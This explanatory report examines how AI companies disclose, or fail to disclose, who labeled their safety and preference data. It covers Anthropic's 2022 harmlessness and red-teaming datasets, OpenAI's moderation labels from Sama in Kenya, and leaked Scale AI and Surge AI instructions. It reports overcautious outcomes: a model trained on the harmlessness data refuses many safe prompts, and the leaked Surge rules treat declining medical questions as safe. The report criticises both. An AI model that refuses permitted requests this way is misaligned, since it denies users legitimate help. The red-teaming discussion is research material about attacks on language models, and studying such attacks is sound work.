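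Later model reports give few details about labelers. The Claude 4 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" but doesn't name any vendors. Google used the words "for example" when describing how it acquired data for Gemini 2.5, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* says it was unclear whether the description was complete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* includes "human-generated text" in a list of training data, which could mean answers written by paid labelers or something else.

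Anthropic, which released large sets of harmlessness labels in 2022, discusses crowd workers in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, the company promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, and refers to wellness standards in its procurement contracts. These standards concern how vendors should treat labelers and don't help readers interpret the labels. For the newer Claude Opus 5, *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

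In a risk report from August 2026, Anthropic counted 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An exchange isn't necessarily a label, but researchers can't supervise work on this scale from a single chat room the way OpenAI's researchers did in 2022. A company could still publish the number of labelers, their effective number and how often they agreed. If the labels carry persistent identifiers and some items have more than one label, a short program can calculate all three.

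### What the Transparency Index counts

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Three indicators concern human-generated data and cover the same topics as the questions OpenAI declined to answer about o3. They belong to a group of 12 on data acquisition, where the companies earned 31% of the points on average. IBM earned all 12, AI21 Labs 11 and Writer 7, and no other company earned more than 4. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none, and OpenAI's only point was for describing its web crawler, so at least these four companies earned nothing on the three human-data indicators.

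In the 2024 edition, much of the new information about human labor came from companies that clarified they used none to create training data, so a high score doesn't prove that a company described its labelers.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55, and they made several stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Transparency probably declined, since seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, but the average doesn't show by how much.

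The rules became more lenient about information held by a vendor. A company can now earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the company generally earns the point by explaining the restriction. It can earn the point on pay, location and protections by stating that it isn't aware of the labelers' working conditions. This is reasonable because readers benefit from learning that a company doesn't know, but it means that even a perfect score wouldn't show that the developer knows who labeled its data.

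The indicators also don't match what another scientist would need. The InstructGPT paper would probably not get the point for working conditions because it doesn't give the labelers' pay, but a company that said it knew nothing about those conditions would get it. None of the three indicators covers how many labelers there were, how much the busiest ones contributed, how often they agreed or whose work the vendor removed. If a vendor manages the labelers, the company has to disclose only the instructions it gave the vendor, which may differ from what the labelers read. All three indicators concern data for building a model, so a company could get every point without describing the people who labeled its safety tests.

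## Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming data: released labels, open definitions

In 2022 Anthropic published harmlessness labels that it had collected itself. It found labelers on marketplaces, wrote the instructions and did the filtering. Outsiders still can't answer some basic questions about these labels, even though they didn't come from a vendor.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the labels. People chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn, and each choice became a preference comparison. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or practical help and picked the better reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior, a practice known as red teaming, and picked the more harmful reply.

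The researchers sent their most important tasks to about 30 select workers, half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons because they took on more work and were paid per task, which rewarded speed. The researchers talked with the select workers every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they also discussed difficult cases.

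A second group, also from Mechanical Turk, did mostly red teaming on a less regular schedule. The companion paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 324 red-teamers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Many of the people who judged harm therefore probably did not take part in the daily conversation with the researchers.

Ganguli and colleagues write that Anthropic collected the red-teaming data directly from these workers between November 2021 and June 2022. The company later used data-labeling services for Claude 4, but it is unclear whether they provided any harmlessness labels. The 2022 papers can't be assumed to describe the people who label data for newer Claude models.

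### Leaving "harmful" undefined

Bai and colleagues mostly let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. They wanted to test whether their training methods worked, so the labelers' idea of harm mattered little as long as a model could learn it. They also hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

Without a fixed definition, what counts as harm in the dataset depends partly on who the labelers are. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found that some labelers wrote red-teaming prompts about violent crimes, while others asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup. Someone replicating the dataset could copy the instructions word for word and still get a different idea of harm from different people. Anthropic surveyed 115 workers from the general Mechanical Turk group,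 of whom 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none were under 25. As with OpenAI's survey, the answers were anonymous, so nobody can link them to labels.

Partway through the project, the researchers partly defined harm for the select workers. In a Slack message with advice on red teaming, they suggested nonsense questions, such as why it is important to put machine screws in pasta, and told workers to view factual inaccuracy as harmful. A select worker who followed this advice would mark a confident answer about the screws as harmful, while a worker in the other group might have thought it was merely silly. Bai and colleagues print the message, but readers would need to know who made each label, and when, to see its effect.

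The researchers also decided not to filter labelers by agreement. They assumed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would judge replies well too, so they picked the select workers from Mechanical Turk by reading the conversations of the roughly 20 most prolific ones. They banned a few people for very poor work.

The researchers had tried something closer to the usual method, in which workers reviewed each other's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between two replies was harder. Filtering by agreement would have removed some of the workers who were testing the model on hard questions.

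With the definitions left open, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. If both replies were equally likely to win, chance-corrected agreement was 0.26, compared with about 0.45 among InstructGPT's training labelers. Bai and colleagues suspect that these comparisons were unusually hard, because their trained model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

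Workers could show how strongly they preferred a reply, and Anthropic's researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest preference. The dataset therefore leaves out the cases that workers marked as doubtful, whereas Redwood's labelers lost their way of expressing doubt because of a mistake.

### What a label can mean

Whether 63% agreement is a problem depends on what the labels are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

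Suppose one reply contains a recipe for methamphetamine and the other a racial slur, and a labeler marks the slur as more harmful. If the label is meant to stand in for the judgment of Anthropic's researchers, it is correct when they would have made the same choice. To check this, a reader needs the instructions, the rulings on difficult cases and the rate of agreement with the researchers. On this reading, 63% agreement is a poor result. Coyne reads InstructGPT's labels this way.

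If the label is evidence about which reply would do more damage, the labeler's knowledge matters. A recipe in a reply might be useless, but a labeler needs some chemistry to know that. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know whether their workers had the expertise to judge answers about drugs or bombs. A reader would also want to know whether the labelers judged independently, because ten people who follow one person's ruling in a chat room provide little more evidence than that person alone.

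Labels can also be used as evidence of what Americans find harmful. The labelers should then resemble the US population, and their disagreement is part of the finding. If 60% of people think the slur is worse, the right result is 60%, which a single label can't record. Coyne advises against using agreement among labelers to validate labels of this kind. The most important missing details here are the labelers' backgrounds and the individual answers behind any majority vote.

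Authority has the strictest requirements. Coyne argues that labelers could have it only if they were a random or representative sample of the public, and probably only if the developer had agreed to be bound by their decisions. To check this, a reader would need to know how the developer drew the sample, who declined to take part and whom the developer removed. Anthropic's labelers don't qualify, because they were volunteers from two marketplaces and the researchers chose some of them for their writing.

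Coyne classifies the work of Bai and colleagues as evidence, citing their hope for the "wisdom of the crowd". He objects, however, that the Slack channel diluted the workers' judgment with the researchers' own. This objection probably applies more to the helpfulness labels than to the harmlessness labels, because the second group of red-teamers had less contact with the researchers.

A research group that uses a vendor may not know whether its labelers gave their own opinions or reproduced someone else's judgments. Suppose the group asks for people's honest opinions about harm, and the vendor removes everyone who often disagrees with a set of gold standard answers. The remaining labels then reflect the judgment of whoever wrote those answers, but the group could publish them in good faith as evidence of public opinion.

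### What the two releases contain

Anthropic released the preference comparisons and the red-teaming conversations as separate datasets. Later papers describe the preference data in simple terms. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, describes a record as a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person preferred. Ganguli and colleagues list every field of the red-teaming data in a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's contents and origin.

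| Information | Preference comparisons, as later papers describe them | Red-teaming conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A prompt and two responses | The whole conversation |
| Human judgment | Which response the labeler preferred | The attacker's rating of their own success, from 0 to 4 |
| Labeler identifier | None described | An anonymous number for each attacker |
| Recruitment source | None described | Upwork or Mechanical Turk |
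| Model | None described | Type and size |
| Purpose | Helpful or harmless subset | The attacker's short description of the plan |
| Automatic scores | None described | Harmlessness of the conversation and of the plan |
| Topic | None described | Tags on a random sample of 1,000 conversations |

The red-teaming data therefore includes persistent labeler identifiers and the recruitment source, while the preference data apparently includes neither. Anthropic had ranked its workers by output, so it knew who had made the comparisons. The identifiers are missing from the preference data because of how Anthropic prepared the release.

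In the red-teaming task, the attacker also chose the more harmful reply at each turn, and Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train their harmlessness model. The same conversations may therefore appear in both releases. If they do, researchers could match the text to identify who made many of the harmlessness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons have no such companion dataset.

Attacker identifiers let readers separate how hard a model is to attack from how skilled its attackers are. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on four types of model in three sizes, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Suppose a skilled attacker succeeds 60% of the time against either of two models, and an unskilled one succeeds 20% of the time. If the skilled attacker makes 100 attempts on model A and 10 on model B, and the unskilled attacker does the reverse, 56% of attacks on A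 will succeed, compared with 24% on B. Without identifiers, B would look much safer even though the two models are equally safe.

To rule this out, the researchers fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

attack result = effect of model type and size + *a* × (harmlessness of the plan) + *b* × (1 if from Mechanical Turk, otherwise 0) + effect of this attacker + error

The attacker term accounts for differences in skill, and *b* accounts for any difference between the two marketplaces. The main results still held. An outsider can repeat the analysis because the release includes every variable it uses. Anthropic published the harmlessness scores but not the program that computes them.

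The analysis can't correct for a definition of harm that the attackers shared. One main result was that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. This trend appeared in the automatic harmlessness scores but not in the attackers' own ratings. The program that computes the scores learned what counts as harmful from the attackers' comparisons, and the researchers trained these same models to score well on it. The finding may be correct, but it depends heavily on what the attackers considered harmful.

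Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.32 on the five-point scale with the attacker's rating included, and 0.55 among the reviewers alone with ratings reduced to success or failure. The datasheet lists the reviewers' topic tags but not their ratings, so outsiders can't recalculate these figures from the release.

The researchers were more open about filtering. They removed conversations that might contain personal information, such as addresses, and published the search pattern they used. Readers can therefore work out what kinds of conversation are missing, which is rarely possible when a vendor does the filtering.

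### From training experiment to safety benchmark

Chehbouni and colleagues report that, by late 2024, other papers had cited Bai and colleagues more than 1,000 times and developers had trained more than 200 models on the preference data. Of the 100 prominent citing papers they surveyed, fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to compare training methods or cited Bai and colleagues as background.

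Labels that contain a pattern a model can learn are often enough for comparing training methods. But if the same data is used to make a model safe, the preferred replies should themselves be safe. Chehbouni and colleagues tested this by reading about 4,200 replies that labelers had judged less harmful. They found that 43.7% were harmful and 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to respond properly, for instance by repeating the question. The other 11.8% were acceptable because the model refused or explained why the request was harmful.

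Labelers compared two replies without saying whether either was safe. They then continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, so the next pair often followed a worse exchange. Bai and colleagues warned that this design was probably not ideal for teaching good behavior and recommended that others do the opposite. The warning is in the paper, but someone who downloads only the comparisons won't see it.

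The choice of topics also affects what models learn. The labelers decided what to attack, and words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, on the full dataset. It then refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. When the researchers removed training prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe prompts fell to 23%. The same change made almost no difference to another of the three models they tested, so the imbalance in topics is only part of the explanation.

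The audit's labeler pool was the researchers themselves, and only one of them labeled each conversation. A different judge, the language model GPT-4o-mini, got quite different results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used it to look for pairs in which the preferred reply was safe and the other unsafe. Only 8% of 49,388 pairs passed. The usual reason for failing was that the rejected reply was safe too, as expected with helpfulness pairs, where both replies may be about cooking. GPT-4o-mini labeled only 6.6% of the preferred replies unsafe.

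The difference from 43.7% is partly due to the mix of data. Harmlessness pairs make up about 27% of the full dataset. If the 49,388 pairs had the same mix and every preferred reply in the helpfulness pairs was safe, the rate that Chehbouni and colleagues found would imply about 12% unsafe replies overall. That is still almost twice the GPT-4o-mini rate, so the two judges' criteria for harm probably differed as well.

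Estimates of the share of wrong labels are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share at 39%, close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers. Those disagreements are errors if the crowdworkers were supposed to apply the researchers' judgment, but if they were giving their own opinions, many of the disputed labels may accurately record what they thought.

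In the most detailed search for errors, *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. For each of the 160,800 training pairs, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They then measured how showing a language model each of these neighbors and its label as an example changed the model's estimate of the human's choice. They flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme results and had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each one with the neighbor that contradicted it most.

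Gemini identified 3,873 flawed records, including some in which the labeler had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. The true number could be much higher, because the search covered only about 5% of the pairs. Gemini also flagged 14.9% of a random sample, which would mean about 24,000 flawed pairs in the whole training set.

These counts also depend on the judge. In the test set, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When Song and colleagues also asked models from Meta and Anthropic, at least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. All three agreed on just 48% of the pairs, so replacing human labelers with AI models didn't remove the need for a definition.

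The errors seem to matter little when the dataset is used to test training methods. Song and colleagues retrained a model after correcting or deleting the flagged training pairs, and its accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.5% to 69.0%. A large difference between two training methods would probably remain after a correction of this size, though a difference of half a point might not. Claims about safety are less secure because a model can match the labels well by learning to prefer the less harmful of two harmful replies.

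Some of the contradictions may not be mistakes. If one labeler thought profanity was worse than bad medical advice and another thought the opposite, both could have followed Anthropic's instructions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered two datasets of human feedback by labelers' consistency. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter requires a way to tell labelers apart. With identifiers, Song and colleagues could have checked whether two contradictory labels came from one inconsistent person or from two people with different ideas of harm.

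## OpenAI's toxicity labels from Sama: the paper and the press investigation

Anthropic mostly let its labelers decide what "harmful" meant. In the same year, OpenAI's researchers instead wrote detailed definitions for a classifier that detects harmful text, and kept revising them. But OpenAI doesn't name the vendors its labelers worked for. Much of what outsiders know about one OpenAI labeling project from that time, in Kenya, comes from a magazine investigation.

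Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, explain how OpenAI built the classifier. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can use it for free, according to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022).

### Definitions and checks in the paper

The classifier scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also gives separate scores for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The definitions make exceptions for some text, such as sex education and hateful remarks quoted to comment on them.

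Customers rarely send harmful text. Hateful threats appeared in only 0.017% of sampled prompts, or about two in 10,000. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. Labelers received some random passages, some that the classifier scored as likely to be harmful, and some that it scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. In a test of this method, about 40% of the selected passages were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones.

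OpenAI held regular calibration sessions to discuss ambiguous passages and cases where the vendors' labelers disagreed with its auditors. The researchers then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. Markov and colleagues published the category definitions but not the full instructions or the decisions made in these sessions.

The auditors also relabeled some of the work. Simple accuracy would have been a poor measure, because someone who marked every prompt as safe would be right about hateful threats 99.98% of the time. For each category, the auditors instead took ten passages that labelers had marked as harmful and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. They then calculated an F1 score:

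F1 = 2 × (passages both marked harmful) / (passages labelers marked harmful + passages auditors marked harmful)

If labelers marked 12 of the 20 passages, auditors marked 14, and 10 of the passages were marked by both, the score would be 20/26, or 0.77. The calculation treats the auditors' labels as correct, so it measures how well the labelers reproduced OpenAI's judgment. Markov and colleagues don't report the scores.

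To find individual mistakes, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and had it score the other half. They flagged passages where the classifier disagreed with the label and audited a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, labelers redid the labels for all the flagged passages.

These checks catch careless errors well, but they are poor at catching errors that arise when all the labelers misunderstand a rule in the same way. Suppose the labelers wrongly mark a certain kind of threat as safe. The classifier learns to give such threats low scores, so auditors rarely see them among the high-scoring passages. Classifiers trained on either half of the data learn the same mistake, so they agree with the labels. Active learning also rarely selects similar passages for labeling. The mistake would probably be discovered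 only if somebody asked about it.

### Results and what OpenAI released

Markov and colleagues measure performance with the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure combines the share of flagged passages that are harmful with the share of harmful passages that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of harmful passages in the test.

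On a public test set, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.97 for sexual content, 0.81 for self-harm, 0.80 for hate, 0.74 for violence and 0.62 for harassment. It scored higher than Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, in every category where the researchers could compare the two, but Perspective scored higher in four of five categories on Jigsaw's test set. Each classifier did better on labels that followed its own definitions, which Markov and colleagues say is not surprising.

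OpenAI's classifier also did slightly better than Perspective on two hate speech datasets that other researchers had labeled. This finding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's vendors labeled the test data correctly.

The purchased labels seem to have helped a great deal in training. In one experiment, adding 60,000 labeled customer passages to a training set of public and synthetic text raised the score for hate on customer text from 0.55 to 0.84. Outsiders can't reanalyze this result because OpenAI withheld the customer text for privacy and legal reasons. It released only the public test set, which has 1,680 passages according to the file name in OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022).

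Markov and colleagues say little about who did the labeling. They write that unnamed "data vendors" chose labelers for their skill and willingness, that counselors vetted the labelers, and that labelers could opt out at any time. They don't report how many labelers there were, where the labelers lived, or how often the labelers agreed with each other.

Where labelers live could affect their labels. The researchers acknowledge that cultural background affects judgments of toxicity and that they designed their categories around mostly American data. They say one subcategory, sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, corresponds most closely to US law. Labelers outside the United States would need detailed instructions to apply it.

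### The Sama project in Kenya

For the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and Sama and interviewed four Sama employees, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending text that November. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

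If the teams were equal in size, each subject had about 12 labelers rather than 36, so one unusually strict person would have had three times as much influence on a category. Separate teams also make categories hard to compare. If the violence team marked more passages than the hate team, its passages may have been worse or its labelers stricter. Persistent labeler identifiers wouldn't show which if nobody worked on two subjects. Sama could have compared the teams' strictness by giving all three the same batch of passages, but Perrigo doesn't report whether it did.

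Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

| Passages per shift | Time per passage, without breaks |
|---|---|
| 70 (Sama) | 7.7 minutes |
| 150 (employees' lower figure) | 3.6 minutes |
| 250 (employees' upper figure) | 2.2 minutes |

At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes just over four minutes. Sama's pace would leave a labeler time to read it and think. At 250 passages a shift, a labeler could keep up only if most passages were short, and would be tempted to skim the long ones. A labeler who stopped reading early would miss harm that appears only near the end and mark the passage as safe. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to mark long texts as safe too often.

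The payments provide a rough check on these figures. OpenAI said the contracts came to about $150,000, and it paid Sama $12.50 an hour. That would buy 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. The teams would have labeled about 93,000 passages at the pace Sama gave, and between 200,000 and 333,000 at the pace the employees gave. Perrigo writes that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of snippets, which fits Sama's figure better. But several people may have labeled each one, so the employees could also be right.

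OpenAI told Perrigo that it set no productivity targets. If so, Sama chose the pace, and OpenAI's researchers may not have known what it was. Sama also paid labelers commission for accuracy and speed, and had senior labelers check the others' work. Perrigo doesn't say how often the senior labelers changed a label before delivery.

All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally. One described recurring visions after reading about sexual abuse, and said that by Friday the week's texts had left him disturbed. Such distress could also affect the labels if people began to skim or avoid the worst passages. A researcher could check whether label quality declined over the week, but only if the labels came with dates.

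### A question without a recorded answer

In early March 2022, a Sama labeler asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label an erotic story as sexual violence. The story opens with a rape, but the victim later begins to reciprocate. The document that contains her question doesn't include a reply. OpenAI declined to comment, and the labeler didn't respond to Perrigo's request for an interview.

An answer would have settled part of the category's definition: whether a victim's later behavior could take a story about rape out of the category. If nobody answered, each labeler had to decide, and similar stories probably received different labels. OpenAI's check with two half-trained classifiers might detect such inconsistency, but if the labelers were consistent, it couldn't show which rule they had followed.

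The definitions that OpenAI published five months later help only a little. The subcategory for illegal sexual activities seems to cover the story's opening, but the paper has no category called "sexual violence", so the labeler may have had different wording. OpenAI may also have answered her elsewhere, for example in a calibration session, but someone trying to replicate the labels would still have to guess.

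By the time she asked, the project was already ending. Sama had canceled all its work for OpenAI in February, eight months early, and delivered the last batch of labels in March. Sama said it withdrew because, in a separate pilot project to collect images, OpenAI had sent "additional instructions" that covered illegal categories. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Sama employees told Perrigo that managers had attributed the cancellation to an earlier TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook.

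After Sama's work ended early, OpenAI would have needed other people to produce any further labels, so the meaning of a label could have changed partway through the dataset.

### Whether Sama's labels trained the classifier in the paper

Perrigo doesn't mention the paper, and Markov and colleagues don't mention Sama. The two accounts overlap as follows.

| | Classifier in the paper | Sama's text labeling |
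|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detecting harmful text for OpenAI and its customers | A toxicity detector, later built into ChatGPT |
| Date | Paper published in August 2022 | November 2021 to March 2022 |
| Subjects | Sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment | Sexual abuse, hate speech, violence |
| Source of text | Customers, public datasets, the web, language models | Apparently the internet, at least in large part |
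| Vendor | Unnamed "data vendors" | Sama |

The entry about ChatGPT is the strongest evidence, because OpenAI confirmed it in a statement to Perrigo. The company also said the work helped it remove toxic text from training data, so some or all of the labels could have gone into a separate filter. Sama's image project used codes such as V2 and V3 for violence. The paper uses similar codes for text but stops at V2, so the two schemes may be related but are not identical.

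OpenAI probably used some of Sama's labels in the classifier or an early version of it, but neither account establishes this. Sama's share of the labels is also unknown. Perrigo couldn't determine whether other vendors worked on the same project, and Markov and colleagues refer to vendors in the plural. The disputed pace and the unanswered question are therefore reasons to ask OpenAI about its labels, but they don't show that the published scores are wrong.

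Both accounts also describe how vendors treated labelers. All four employees told Perrigo that counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful, while Sama said that individual and group sessions were available at any time. OpenAI said its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered one-to-one counseling and let people refuse work without penalty. Markov and colleagues say similar things about their vendors. If Sama was one of those vendors, the paper's few details about its labelers came partly from a company whose employees dispute them.

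### Later disclosures

OpenAI has since added little about the labelers. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers a newer classifier, released in 2024. It mentions "expert annotation", names no vendor, and refers readers to the 2022 paper for details of how people labeled the data.

The document links to the public test set from 2022 but gives scores for 13 categories. Five of these, including advice on committing crimes, weren't in the 2022 paper. Somebody must have labeled text for those five, but the document doesn't identify who. The public files are unlikely to contain those labels, since a January 2025 record of the release shows no changes after August 2022.

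This makes it harder to judge progress. The score for violence rose from 0.74 in the paper to 0.88 for the newer classifier. If OpenAI used the original labels for the old categories, the newer classifier matches them better, but if it had the whole test set relabeled, some of the improvement could come from the new labels.

The lawsuits against Sama mostly concern work other than OpenAI's labels, as in these two cases. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a legal fight in Kenya over psychological harm to people who moderated Facebook and Instagram through Sama. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports another case against Meta and Sama.

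A proposed class action against OpenAI itself could reveal more about its current vendors. Two ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of private chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If the case goes far enough for the two sides to exchange documents, OpenAI may have to identify some of those companies, though not necessarily the ones it used in 2022.

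Nobody will be able to repeat the labeling with Sama. The company announced in January 2023 that it would stop working with text and sensitive content. In April 2026 it said it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was closing down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors reported in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). Unless OpenAI kept its own records, the instructions, the names of the labelers and any answer to the question from March 2022 may be lost when Sama closes.

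## Leaked files from Scale AI and Surge AI: instructions and filtering inside a vendor

The Sama labeler's question became public only because a journalist obtained internal documents. In 2025, Scale AI and Surge AI accidentally exposed far more such material by keeping working files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The files cover steps that research papers usually leave out, such as changes to instructions and decisions about which labelers to remove. Most of the projects were commercial chatbot work, not published safety research, so the leaks don't discredit any particular paper. But researchers have bought labels from both companies, and a vendor has little reason to run a research project very differently from a commercial one.

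### Scale AI's manuals and worker lists

*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes Business Insider's June 2025 review of 85 Scale AI documents, totaling thousands of pages, about work for Google, Meta and xAI. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google that described weaknesses of its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and explained how labelers should address them. The Meta files included labeled speech clips and standards for expressiveness. xAI had at least ten projects, including "Project Xylophone", a set of 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation on many topics.

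AI companies still use project codenames. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents from an OpenAI project in which people read users' chats. A codename can keep labelers from knowing whose chatbot they are judging, but some of Scale AI's Google files still carried Google's branding. Labelers who saw the branding may have rated Bard more kindly or more harshly than those who didn't, and no one could tell why from the labels.

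Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. Ticong doesn't report any tampering, but editable instructions can change between shifts, and only the edit history shows which version a labeler read. A research group normally treats its instructions as a fixed text that it can print in an appendix.

Spreadsheets listed labelers' private email addresses next to ratings such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Other documents named people whom Scale AI had "mistakenly banned", so the company knew its filtering sometimes removed the wrong people. With records like these, a vendor could tell a client how many labelers it had removed from a project and how many of those removals were errors. A paper could report both numbers without naming anyone.

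Scale AI told Business Insider that it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly.

### Spam in a Google project

In the same month, the magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI program to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes the report. Scale AI was supposed to staff the program with experts in relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

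Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because Scale AI had trouble catching them all. A former manager who reviewed the work said that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but that nobody checked whether the contractors had them. The manager also remembered Scale AI assigning 800 spammers to the team at once.

A Scale AI spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The two accounts are partly compatible, since Scale AI could have paid a spammer and still deleted the work before delivery. How much bad data reached Google depends on how well the filtering worked. A plausible but wrong answer from someone who falsely claimed a chemistry degree is much harder to find than gibberish, especially if the reviewer doesn't know chemistry either.

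Some of the filtering was crude. According to Inc., memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. The journalist Jon Gold, citing Rest of World, writes that workers on Scale AI's site Remotasks learned in March 2024 that the site could no longer "provide service in your location".

Excluding a whole country removes its honest labelers along with its spammers. This might mainly shrink the workforce for a dataset of computer code, but for a dataset about insults to religion, excluding Egypt and Pakistan would leave out many Muslims' judgments of what is offensive. A reader might conclude that the remaining labelers broadly agreed, without knowing that an anti-fraud measure had narrowed the pool.

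Blocking countries doesn't reliably keep people out, either. Some banned spammers returned by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts, in which people with US or European accounts hire someone elsewhere to do the work and split the pay. The recorded country is then wrong, and a persistent labeler identifier tracks an account instead of a person. If three people share one account, their disagreements about what is harmful could look like one labeler's inconsistency.

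### Surge AI's safety rules

The Surge AI leak shows the wording of safety instructions. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance", last updated on July 16, 2024. The document covers subjects such as medical advice, violence and hate speech. Inc. also states that DataAnnotation.Tech, where the contractors work, is a Surge AI subsidiary.

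Some of the rules depend on small differences in a user's question. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" But if the user asks how people break into office buildings, it can give "a general, high-level explanation" of avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances.

If 60 of 1,000 chatbot answers explain in general terms how people commit a crime, labelers who follow this rule will mark all 60 as safe. If Surge AI changed the rule to prohibit any explanation of a crime, the share of answers marked unsafe would rise by six percentage points, even with the same labelers and answers. If the rule instead allowed a "brief" explanation rather than a "high-level" one, labelers would judge length instead of detail. They would accept a one-line tip for defeating a particular lock but might reject a long, vague account of how burglars work.

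The medical rule is simpler: medical advice is "always prohibited", and the chatbot should tell users to consult a professional. If a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child, and one chatbot gives the correct dose while another declines, Surge AI's rule makes the refusal the safe answer. If one added word limited the ban to *inaccurate* medical advice, both answers would be safe, and labelers would probably prefer the one with the dose. A model trained on labels made under the original rule could learn to refuse medical questions even when it could answer them correctly.

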